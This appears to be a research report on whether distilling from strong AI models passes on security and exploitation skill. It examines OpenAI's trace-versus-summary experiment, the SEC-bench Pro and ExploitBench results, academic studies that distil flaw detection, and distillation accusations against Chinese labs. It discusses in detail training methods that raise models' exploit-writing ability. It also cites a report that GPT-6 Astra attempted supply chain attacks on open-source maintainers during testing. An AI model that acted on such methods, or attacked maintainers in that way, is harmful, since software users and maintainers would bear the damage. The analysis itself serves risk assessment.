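A machine check can remove this ceiling, most simply by filtering the teacher's solutions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as drawing many solutions, keeping the correct ones and training on those. If a teacher solves each of 100 problems 40% of the time and writes one solution per problem, 60% of the training solutions will be wrong. With eight attempts per problem, about 98 of the 100 problems will have at least one correct solution. A student trained on the correct solutions alone could learn to solve more than 40% of new problems.

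Filtering the teacher's answers can help students only slightly. Javaheri and colleagues gave the teacher eight attempts at each question and kept one correct solution, which raised students' scores by about one point at best. Allowing 32 or 64 attempts worked slightly less well. Guha and colleagues also found little benefit from filtering out bad answers. Filtering can't supply a solution to a problem the teacher never solves.

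RL after distillation has no such restriction, because the checker rewards any solution that works, including one the teacher would never have written. The student starts with the teacher's methods and can then improve on them. *Mixed Distillation Helps Smaller Language Model Better Reasoning* (2023) is an early case of small students overtaking larger models. It trained students on solutions written partly as programs, and they scored higher than large language models on SVAMP, but SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems.

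A student could also train by writing exploits that are scored by a grader like the one in ExploitBench, and eventually do better than its teacher. But if it never produces a working exploit, rewarding only complete success gives it nothing to learn from. It would need some of the teacher's successful attempts to start from, or partial credit for steps such as triggering the flaw.

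## Does training on a teacher's security work make a student better at exploiting flaws?

The most direct evidence is an experiment that OpenAI described in November 2026, when it announced new protections against unauthorised distillation. The detailed figures appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site.

The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, which presumably means one about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released that September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The teacher therefore had plenty of skill to pass on.

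OpenAI had the teacher do programming and defensive security work, then trained two copies of one student model on that work. One copy's training data included the teacher's full reasoning traces, while the other's included only summaries of that reasoning. OpenAI then gave both copies light reinforcement learning and ran them on two security tests, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro.

Using defensive work makes the experiment realistic. OpenAI initially limited the public version of GPT-6 Astra to defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked it from writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anyone copying that version would have had to rely mostly on defensive work too.

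### How SEC-bench Pro works

ExploitBench gives the model the fix for a flaw and measures how far it gets towards a full exploit, whereas *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) withholds the fix and requires only an input that triggers the flaw. Its 344 tasks come from real flaws: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (the JavaScript engine in Firefox) and 137 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

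The model gets the source code and is told which part to examine and what types of flaw and error to expect. It has 90 minutes to write a program that causes that error. It may not use fuzzing (automatically trying huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks), so it has to work out from the code what will go wrong.

The grader runs each submission on the flawed, repaired and latest versions of the software. A language model is used to judge from the crash reports whether the intended flaw caused the crash. When Lee and colleagues checked this judge, 99.1% of the successes it credited were real, and it identified 97.2% of all real successes. Counting crashes alone would have been much less accurate. For example, Kimi K2.5 made V8 crash on seven tasks, but only two of those crashes came from the intended flaw.

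SEC-bench Pro tests more of the search for a flaw than ExploitBench does, but its tasks end long before a working attack. It also gives no partial credit.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested the students with different reasoning limits, measured in a weighted count of output tokens. The largest was about 520,000.

| Test | Reasoning budget | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces | Difference |
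|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 520,000 | Before RL | 13.9% | 20.3% | +6.4 |
| ExploitBench | 520,000 | After RL | 26.2% | 36.0% | +9.8 |
| ExploitBench | 16,000 | After RL | 18.0% | 13.6% | −4.4 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 520,000 | Before RL | 1.5% | 13.3% | +11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 520,000 | After RL | 30.6% | 38.4% | +7.8 |

At the largest budget, the student trained on full traces did better than the other student on both tests, before and after RL. If OpenAI used all 344 SEC-bench Pro tasks, that student triggered about 46 flaws before RL and the other about five, a gap too large to be explained by luck. After RL, the counts were about 132 and 105. Luck on individual tasks would produce a gap that large between two equally good students only about one time in 30.

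The ExploitBench results are less certain because the benchmark has only 41 flaws. A lead of 9.8 points is equivalent to going from no progress to a complete exploit on four of them. The two tests are also not fully independent, because both use publicly reported V8 flaws and may share some.

All these results come from one student model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs it gets and how much computing is used to train it, and 日本時事新聞 reports neither amount. OpenAI plans to repeat the comparison with other students and training methods.

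### What the reinforcement learning contributed

RL made a bigger difference than the choice between summaries and full traces. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29.1 points and that of the student trained on full traces by 25.1. On ExploitBench, the gains were 12.3 and 15.7 points. After RL, the student trained on summaries scored higher on both tests than the other student had before RL. A developer who could get only summaries but knew how to run RL might therefore get a better model than one who had the full traces but did not run RL.

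The student probably already had much of the necessary skill before the light round of RL but wasn't finishing the tasks. For example, it may have stopped too early or never tested its idea against the real program. The RL is unlikely to have taught it enough about browsers and operating systems to take it from 1.5% to 30.6%.

The difference in scoring may also explain why the same student got 13.9% on ExploitBench. A student that always reached the faulty code but never triggered the flaw would score zero on SEC-bench Pro. On ExploitBench, it would earn two of the 16 flags each time and score 12.5%, if OpenAI averages the flags as Epoch AI does.

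These results also help explain why the student learned less from summaries than from full traces in Anthropic's coding experiment. The summaries may have trained the student to think too little, or they may have lacked necessary steps. RL should shrink the gap in the first case but not in the second. RL shrank the advantage of full traces from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, but the advantage grew by 3.4 points on ExploitBench. Both explanations may be partly right, since RL greatly helped the student trained on summaries but didn't let it catch up.

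The tasks OpenAI used for RL also matter. If RL rewarded the students for triggering flaws, some of their final skill came from that practice and not from the teacher. Giving the same RL to a copy of the student not trained on the teacher's work would show how much skill came from practice.

### Why summaries did better on a small budget

With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%. 日本時事新聞 describes this as the pattern at low budgets after RL, although the gap at this budget amounts to less than two complete exploits.

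The simplest explanation is that a student trained on long traces writes long traces. It may use up 16,000 tokens before trying anything, while a student trained on summaries makes its first attempt sooner. Some of Griot and colleagues' student models also ran out of tokens this way.

SEC-bench Pro also shows how much limits matter. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22.3% of the V8 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 47.6%, but Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 67 of the 103 tasks. Among the tasks that each model finished, Opus 4.6 solved 61.1% and GPT-5.5 solved 48.0%. Opus 4.6 may have finished the easier tasks, so this doesn't prove that it was the better model, but it does show that a ranking can change with the time allowed. Lee and Brumley limit ExploitBench by turns partly because a limit on cost penalises models that reason at length. A limit on tokens has much the same effect.

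The student trained on full traces also gained more from a larger token budget. Increasing the budget from 16,000 to 520,000 tokens added 22.4 points to its score, but only 8.2 to the other student's. If both scores rose by a constant amount with each doubling of the budget, the two students would score the same at about 47,000 tokens. Persistence helps on ExploitBench because a model keeps every flag it earns during a run, even if later attempts fail.

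The large budget is more relevant for judging the danger, because an attacker who wants to break into a browser can let a model work for a long time. But the reversal makes it harder to tell whether the full traces taught the student how to approach security problems or mainly how to keep working productively for longer. To find out, researchers could train another copy on equally long traces from an unrelated subject, such as mathematics, and see how much of the advantage it gained.

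### The two missing baselines

OpenAI compared two kinds of copying, so the results don't reveal how much either kind improved the student. The calculation would be:

gain from full traces = (full traces − summaries) + (summaries − untrained student)

On ExploitBench, the first bracket is 9.8 points after RL. The second bracket is unknown because 日本時事新聞 gives no score for the student before training. It could be negative, since fine-tuning sometimes makes a model worse, as it did for the students that Ma and colleagues trained on rewritten traces. Isolating the effect of copying would also require giving the untrained student the same RL.

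Other models' scores on SEC-bench Pro help estimate how much OpenAI's student may have improved. When Lee and colleagues tested six models, GPT-5.5 solved 58.4% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 39.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 30.8%. GLM-5, the best of the three models with downloadable weights, solved 3.8%. If the student was initially about as good as GLM-5, it improved enormously and ended up close to GPT-5.4. These comparisons are rough because the test settings probably differed.

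Newer downloadable models are much stronger. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 62.8%, according to *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. That is well above both of OpenAI's students after all their training. A student that started from a model this strong would have less to learn from the teacher, and the difference between summaries and full traces might be larger or smaller than the one OpenAI measured.

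The teacher's scores are easier to estimate. Android Central and Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* both report that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. If the teacher in the experiment did equally well, the better student got 36% of its teacher's score. 机器之心 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and weaker OpenAI model, scored 79.1% on SEC-bench Pro. If the teacher scored at least that, as it probably did, the student got no more than about half its teacher's score.

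How much of the gap to a perfect ExploitBench score the training closed depends on the student's score before any training. If the student started at 5%, training with full traces and RL closed 33% of the gap, and training with summaries and RL closed 22%. If it started at 30%, full traces and RL closed only 9%, and the student trained with summaries and RL ended up worse than it started.

I think a low starting score is more likely, since one of the copies scored just 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro after fine-tuning.

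### Security training without a stronger teacher

A Chinese team called MopMonk AI did publish scores from before and after security training, though its model had no stronger teacher. The team started from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and continued its pretraining on more than 240 billion tokens of text about reasoning, maths, code and security. The model then turned experts' notes into guides and used them to attack real flaws in isolated test environments. The team checked these attempts and trained the model on a selection of them.

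机器之心 reports the team's results:

| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Write working exploits for 869 real flaws | 15.2% | 24.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Trigger 344 real flaws | 62.8% | 71.0% |
| Cybench | Solve 40 hacking-competition puzzles | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| CWE-bench v2 | Find and repair flaws in 250 C and C++ programs | 57.6% | 62.0% |

The model went from 132 working exploits to 211 on ExploitGym, so training on security work can make a model substantially better at exploiting flaws. A developer doesn't need a stronger model's outputs to do this. This model improved by practicing on tasks with checkable results, and some of the improvement in OpenAI's students may have come from the same kind of practice.

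The experiment can't separate the effect of the successful attempts from that of the 240 billion tokens. MopMonk's model could also consult a security reference during the tests, which may account for some of the gain. The team reports that many failed exploits came from gaps in knowledge, such as how a particular memory allocator keeps track of free space, rather than from poor reasoning.

MopMonk's developers argue that copying experts' actions directly would have worked less well. They say a model that has learned a fixed sequence of tool calls may fail when the target has different defences, whereas one trained on its own attempts has learned an approach it can carry out. They varied the defences around each flaw and combined separate flaws into longer attacks to encourage flexibility. Their argument also applies to distillation, because a teacher's records are someone else's sequence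 of actions too. But the article doesn't describe them training a second model by direct copying to test the argument.

### From defence to attack

OpenAI concluded that enough full traces of permitted work can teach a student skills beyond that work. It therefore argues that protecting reasoning traces limits the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The experiment supports part of this. Both students began as the same model, and the intended difference in their training was that one saw the teacher's reasoning traces and the other saw only summaries. The reasoning came entirely from programming and defensive work, yet how much of it the students saw changed how well they did on tests of attacking software. The traces must have contained something useful for attack that the summaries left out.

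It is less clear how far the students had to generalize from their training. Defenders often trigger a flaw to confirm that it is real and that their fix works. 机器之心 reports that attackers could exploit fewer than 5% of the problems that scanners flag, and argues that the only reliable way to identify those is to build a working attack. If OpenAI's defensive tasks included reproducing flaws, SEC-bench Pro tested the students on almost the same task they had trained on.

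ExploitBench also tests later stages of an attack, but its overall score doesn't show how far each student got. Of the 656 flags across the 41 flaws, 205 are for reaching or triggering a flaw. If every flag counts equally, the student trained on summaries earned about 172 flags, which could all have come from reaching and triggering flaws. The student trained on full traces earned about 236, so at least 31 must have come from later stages, such as gaining control over memory.

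That is modest evidence that training on defensive work can lead to real attacking skill. The same total of 236 flags could also come from nearly complete exploits for 15 flaws and no progress on the other 26, which would be much more alarming. A breakdown by flag would show which happened.

The experiment also doesn't show that the security work made the student better at exploiting flaws. The teacher also did ordinary programming, and a student that became better at reading code and debugging would probably improve at exploiting flaws too. Training one copy of the student on the programming traces alone would test this. If that copy did just as well, the danger would be no smaller, but a company would have to protect its model's reasoning on all programming, because protecting only the traces of security work would do little good.

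OpenAI has a commercial and political interest in these conclusions. In the document that reports the experiment, it also defends hiding the model's reasoning from customers, and supports tighter chip export controls and a law that would let the US government sanction foreign groups for this kind of copying. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong. OpenAI did, however, publish the result at the small budget, which weakens its own case.

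Skill on these benchmarks may also not extend to all software. Both supply the source code, but attackers often have only the finished program and must work out what its code does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) tested five leading models on 262 such programs, built from private code the models could not have seen in training. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average score of 61.4%, but fully solved only 31.5% of them. Zhang concludes that strong security skills with source code do not yet transfer to finished programs. That may be too strong, since 61.4% is far from failure and the tasks may simply be harder. Still, a student that learned from a teacher's work on source code could have considerable trouble when the source is unavailable.

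## What have academic studies found about teaching models to detect flaws?

The published figures from OpenAI's experiment leave out the student's score before training. Academic groups have published fuller comparisons, but for the easier task of deciding whether a piece of code contains a flaw. Most also ask the model to name the type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Their students are small models that a university can afford to train many times.

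### How VulnLLM-R learned from two teachers

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to detect flaws, using DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as teachers. They picked two teachers because the models reason differently, and one tends to raise false alarms while the other tends to miss flaws. For training, they assembled nearly 13,000 pieces of code with known answers, about four fifths in C or C++ and the rest in Python. Roughly half contained a flaw.

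Each teacher analysed each piece of code eight times. Nie and colleagues threw out any trace that ended in a wrong answer or ran past 32,000 tokens, and kept the shortest correct one. This left most of the code without a usable trace, because both teachers had failed every time. The researchers studied typical failures and wrote 73 short notes on 19 types of flaw. For division by zero, for example, they wrote that the model should verify that the code checks the divisor first. Adding these notes to the prompt increased the number of correct traces by about 30%. They then removed the notes, so the student saw only the code and the teacher's analysis.

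The student trained first on the full traces and then on shorter versions written by DeepSeek-R1. Griot and colleagues found that students learn less from shortened traces than from full ones, but this student saw both, and the second round improved its scores. Nie and colleagues think the second round stopped the student from repeating itself and exceeding its length limit. The finished model writes an average of 362 tokens per answer.

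In the same study, adding 17,000 general reasoning examples from maths, science and programming did not help the student detect flaws, and neither did adding the programming examples alone. This suggests that general coding traces may not be enough to teach security skill, at least for a small model that has already trained on a lot of code. The result is relevant to whether OpenAI's students gained their security skill from the teacher's ordinary programming work. Reinforcement learning after distillation made the student worse. Full reward required naming the right type of flaw, which is hard, so the student learned to call most code safe.

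### Did the reasoning help?

VulnLLM-R scored higher than both teachers on every group of tests, and higher than its base model, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) and recall (the share of flaws found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The more useful comparison is between different ways of training the same student model. One copy learned only the correct answers, without any reasoning, while another learned from the teachers' raw reasoning traces, including those that ended in wrong answers.

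| Test code | Answers only | Raw traces | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, all flaw types | 0.797 | 0.675 | 0.723 |
| Python, types not in training | 0.497 | 0.580 | 0.719 |
| C, all flaw types | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.737 |
| C, types not in training | 0.683 | 0.359 | 0.776 |
| Java | 0.727 | 0.690 | 0.870 |

The copy trained only on answers did best overall on the tests, which consist mostly of familiar types of flaw. On unfamiliar types, the copy trained with the full method did much better. One would expect this if the first copy had memorised what certain flaws look like and the second had learned something about how to analyse code.

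Training on the raw traces, however, worked less well than training on bare answers in four of the five rows. The teachers' reasoning helped this student only after the researchers had filtered, corrected and shortened it. Guha and colleagues had found that filtering out wrong answers made little difference in maths. Nie and colleagues suggest that a small model already has enough maths knowledge that some bad examples do little harm, but has to get much of its security knowledge from the traces.

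The Java result is less impressive than it looks because the test came entirely from Juliet, a collection of artificial programs made for testing security tools. VulnLLM-R never trained on Java, but its training data included Juliet's C and C++ programs, so the model may have recognised the same kinds of artificial flaw in another language. The Python test has only 142 programs, so the result for unfamiliar types of flaw rests on few cases. The same model scores 0.601 on C and C++ in another comparison in the paper, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution.

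### Four other students

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on traces from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. Each test pairs a flawed piece of C or C++ code with its fixed version, and Qwen3-4B has to identify the flaw in the first and recognise that it is gone from the second. Another language model compares its explanation with the known cause, so a correct guess with the wrong reason gets no credit. The test code is newer than the training code.

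*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 as the teacher and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the student. The student could look up other parts of the program, such as the functions that call the one it was examining. This matters because whether a function is safe can depend on what its callers check. In a sample of 138 flawed functions, an AI judge decided that 71.7% needed evidence from elsewhere in the program.

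The other two studies used quite different data. In *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits*, Putra, Saputra and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to teach the smaller Qwen3-4B to explain known flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often control money. In *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short flawed programs with explanations, then trained five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on these examples.

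| Study | Student | Teacher | Training data | Measure | Before | After distillation | After RL | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | About 13,000 pieces of code | F1 on C | Lower than after | 0.737 | Worse | Lower than student's |
| Li, Yu and Wang | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15,594 pieces of code, before filtering | Pairs right, with the right cause | 7.45% | 14.95% | 21.08% | 21.55% |
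| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 900 functions | Pairs right | 6.6% | 26.4% | 37.8% | 27.3% |
| Putra and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 710 flaws from audits | Explanations that match the auditor's | 11.1% | 25.6% | Not tried | Not reported |
| Wei and colleagues | Five models, 1B to 8B | GPT-4o | Programs written by GPT-4o | Accuracy on real code | About 50% for most | About 60% for most | Not tried | 53.3% |

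The scores can't be compared between rows, and "before" can mean different things. In Putra and colleagues' study, the copy that scored 11.1% had already trained on human auditors' explanations, so the rise to 25.6% comes from adding the teacher's reasoning. Both copies saw the correct explanations, which makes this a stronger comparison than one with an untrained model. A slightly different fine-tuning method gave scores of 9.0% and 31.9%. The score reached 43.7% when the student wrote five drafts and an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B checked and merged them.

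Claude Opus 4.7 was given only the function itself, while its student could search the rest of the program, so the student's higher score doesn't show that it had become better at analyzing code than Claude.

In the cleanest result, from Li, Yu and Wang, distillation doubled the student's score, and RL then brought it almost level with its teacher's. With eight attempts at each pair, the student solved 22.23% of the pairs at least once before training, 34.62% after distillation and 47.01% after RL, compared with 42.03% for the teacher. So the distilled student could solve more problems, and solved them more often, although eight attempts are too few to show what the base model could eventually have solved. Their RL succeeded where Nie and colleagues' had failed, probably because it rewarded finding the flaw's true cause. When they instead rewarded naming the right type of flaw, their student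 also learned to call nearly everything safe.

### When the teacher already knows the answer

To get correct traces on hard problems, researchers can give the teacher model the answer and ask for an analysis that leads to it. Li, Yu and Wang call this rationalization. They give the teacher the type of flaw, its public description and the code change that fixed it. The resulting trace reads as if the teacher found the flaw itself, although it was given the answer. A student model that improves after training on such traces has learned partly from the people who found and documented the flaws.

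The traces can also teach bad habits. Li, Yu and Wang trained one student on answer-guided traces and another on traces that the teacher had produced without help. The student trained on unaided traces scored three times as high. The other had learned to mention facts that its teacher had read in the prompt, and in tests it made up flaw types and official identification numbers for code that had no such flaws. Removing the reasoning from the answer-guided traces and keeping only the final analysis raised that student's score by 37%, but it was still far below the other's. Qwen3-4B scored 7.45% before training, but 5.36% after training with R2Vul and 4.63% with ReVD, two published methods that use answer-guided traces.

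Yet answer-guided traces helped Putra and colleagues' student, whose teacher saw the auditor's explanation. This may be because every contract in their explanation test had a flaw, so a student that habitually described flaws with confidence could never raise a false alarm. On Li, Yu and Wang's paired code, the same habit would make a student wrongly flag every fixed version.

As a compromise, Li, Zhang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 what type of flaw each flawed function contained, but not where it was or how it worked. They gave no hint for safe functions. The teacher still had to search for the evidence, but the presence of a hint could reveal that the function was flawed. Wei and colleagues' data has a related weakness. GPT-4o wrote each program around a chosen flaw, which is much easier than finding one in someone else's code. The automatic filter checked that the program compiled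 and was short, but didn't check that the flaw was real.

Rejection sampling, the filtering that Nie and colleagues used, can still let made-up explanations through. The teacher never sees the answer, but the researcher uses it to decide which traces the student will see. Suppose a teacher can't tell whether some code is flawed and picks "flawed" or "safe" at random. In eight attempts, it has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once, and the explanation it made up for that answer goes into the training set. If the code is flawed and the teacher must also guess which of 20 equally likely types it is, the chance falls to 18%. Safe code has no type to name, so lucky guesses pass the filter more easily. Li, Yu and Wang reduced this effect by keeping a trace only if its explanation matched the known cause.

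This helps explain how VulnLLM-R could beat both its teachers. Its training set contained only answers the teachers got right, either on their own or after reading the researchers' notes. The improvement is real, but it comes from both the teachers' skill and human knowledge of the answers. The distinction may not matter much to a developer who wants to copy a commercial model, because public databases list thousands of fixed flaws and can supply the answers for free.

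### Does the student see the flaw or a clue to it?

A student model can score well by detecting features that merely tend to accompany flaws. Functions in Juliet's programs originally have names like "good" and "bad", so researchers have to rename them. When Nie and colleagues used only repaired functions as examples of safe code, the student learned shortcuts. A repair often adds just one line, such as a check, and a model can learn to look for that kind of line without learning what it protects. The researchers had to include ordinary code that had never been flawed.

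Putra and colleagues trained a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model to detect flaws, using labels and no teacher model, and it reached 98.25% accuracy. That score may partly reflect differences other than flaws, because the flawed code came from audit reports and the safe code came from 500 large blockchain projects. The researchers matched the number of functions in the two sets, but code from different sources can differ in many other ways. All eight larger models they fine-tuned on the same data also scored above 90%, but struggled to explain the flaws.

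Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is more common. In the collection from which Wei and colleagues took their real code, 71% of the functions are safe. If their test kept that mix, a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71%, close to their best student's 73.3% and well above GPT-4o's 53.3%. GPT-4o scored 90.7% on Juliet's artificial programs, which is another sign that such programs make detection look easier than it is.

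Pairs of flawed and fixed code are a better test because the two versions differ in little besides the flaw. A model that always answers "flawed" finds every flaw but gets no pair right. Flipping a coin for each version would get 25% of pairs right, so the 26.4% that Li, Zhang and colleagues' student model scored after distillation is close to chance. The base model scored only 6.6%, mainly because it tended to give both versions the same answer.

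The share of pairs with both answers wrong helps to separate skill from guessing. A guesser gets as many pairs completely wrong as completely right. If accuracy covers the same pairs, the share is

both wrong = 1 + both right − 2 × accuracy

| Model | Accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.3% | 6.6% | 2.0% | 4.6 |
| After distillation | 54.5% | 26.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 |
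| After RL | 63.3% | 37.8% | 11.2% | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, function only | 62.1% | 27.3% | 3.1% | 24.2 |

On this reading, distillation made the student only slightly better at telling flawed code from fixed code, and most of the improvement came from RL. But RL could not have started without distillation. When the researchers applied RL directly to the base model, the model never used its search tool, so training had nothing to reinforce. The reward also depended partly on citing the same evidence as the teacher, and adding that part raised the share of correct pairs from 28.9% to 37.8%. Some of the gain from RL therefore also came from learning from Claude.

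Li, Yu and Wang's scores are harder to reach by luck because the student must give the right cause. Their student got 14.95% of pairs right and 2.97% completely wrong after distillation, compared with 7.45% and 3.76% before. This is good evidence that it had learned to recognise some flaws. They also showed how much the usual scoring overstates a model's ability. In a sample of 400 answers, the untrained Qwen3-4B correctly answered "flawed" 138 times. It named the right type in only 16 of those cases, and gave the wrong reason in nine of the 16. In about eight others it gave the right reason but the wrong type, so it had found the actual flaw in about 15 of the 138.

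### How far the skill carries

Li, Zhang and colleagues kept each project's code entirely in either the training set or the test set. They then ran a second test on 648 functions from another collection, which also shared no projects with the training set. On this test, the share of correct pairs rose from 9.3% to 24.8% after distillation and to 30.2% after RL. The share of pairs completely right minus the share completely wrong, calculated as before, was 0.4 points for the base model, 10.8 after distillation and 14.0 after RL. The modest gain from distillation therefore held up on the new collection, but most of the extra gain from RL did not.

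VulnLLM-R got only 5.08% of pairs right on Li, Yu and Wang's test, less than Qwen3-4B without further training. In 89.61% of pairs, it failed to report the known flaw in either version. They did not test the model VulnLLM-R was built from, so VulnLLM-R may still be better than that model. Their data also covers 179 types of flaw, several times as many as VulnLLM-R trained on, and VulnLLM-R had learned to name types in very short answers instead of explaining causes. Even so, its ability to handle unfamiliar flaws seems much weaker here than in its developers' tests.

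VulnLLM-R did better at searching whole projects after extra training on records of o3 using a tool to look up functions. On five programs with known flaws, it found nearly as many as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet while raising fewer false alarms. The scoring was generous because a model got credit for flagging any one of the functions that the official fix changed. Claude flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, so it could have found flaws there by luck. VulnLLM-R also found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of five popular projects. It can't have memorised these, and they are probably the best evidence that its skill is useful outside benchmarks.

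Wei and colleagues likewise report nine new flaws, which security experts confirmed. Their list is less convincing, because one of the nine is that a function is too complex.

### From a warning to an exploit

None of these studies tested whether a student could exploit the flaws it found. A detector outputs a label and perhaps an explanation, whereas OpenAI's students had to write inputs that triggered flaws. Even the first step on Lee and Brumley's ladder requires working code. A good detector could help an attacker decide where to look, but ExploitBench measures only the steps after that.

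Many of the warnings would also be false. Real software contains far more safe functions than flawed ones, so Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their student model on 16 safe functions for every flawed one. It raised nearly eight false alarms for each flaw it correctly reported.

VulnLLM-R mistakenly flagged a function that checked that a file existed and then opened it, on the grounds that an attacker could swap the file in between. That is a real type of flaw, but the file was probably in a protected system directory where an ordinary user can't make the swap. A detector can miss this because the code alone doesn't show it. Someone trying to build an exploit would soon find out, because the attack would fail.

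Putra and colleagues come closest to covering the later stages, since their system is meant to explain how to reproduce and repair a flaw. But they scored the system's text against the auditor's report and never ran an attack. When all four parts of the system worked in sequence on 44 flawed contracts, it detected 42 of the flaws and explained 18 correctly. It also got the severity and the repair right for only seven.

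## Do released models accused of copying have their alleged teachers' security skills?

The student models in those studies were small, and none were tested on breaking into computer systems. Several Chinese companies have been accused of copying American models on a far larger scale, and government institutes have tested some of these companies' models on real exploits. The interesting comparison is between such a model and its alleged teacher, the model that accusers name as the source of its training text. Nobody has publicly proved which model learned from which.

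### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The breakdown in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is very uneven:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL, rewording politically sensitive questions |
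| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, details in the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

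This is good evidence that the companies collected Claude's replies on purpose. It can't show how much their models learned, because Anthropic could see the requests but not the training that followed. Security work also doesn't appear among the targets, although coding and tool use are closely related to it.

Later figures are much larger. Anthropic reported in September that seven Chinese developers had run such campaigns. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the largest, by Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Zhipu, which operates as Z.ai outside China and makes the GLM models, was another of the seven. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that in October Anthropic again accused Zhipu and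 Moonshot of extracting its models' reasoning to reproduce it in their own.

Three US security agencies made the broadest accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of text from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 as well as data from Claude's Opus 4 series.

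Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. They correctly date R1's release to early 2025, but most of the 12 models came out after that. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. Even so, GPT-5 and those two Claude models came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly copied them.

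The list for Moonshot is odd for a different reason. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to use its outputs. These problems make the advisory a poor guide to which teacher contributed to which model, but they don't refute the main accusation, since the agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish.

The replies have mostly not addressed the details. Alibaba did not respond to questions from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and Z.ai did not comment when Axios covered a similar claim about GLM-5.2 in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls the accusations an attempt to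 hold back China's progress and says distillation is common throughout the industry, which is true but doesn't address whether Alibaba used it on Claude.

### How much text did they get?

The amount of text in a set of exchanges depends on their length as well as their number. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

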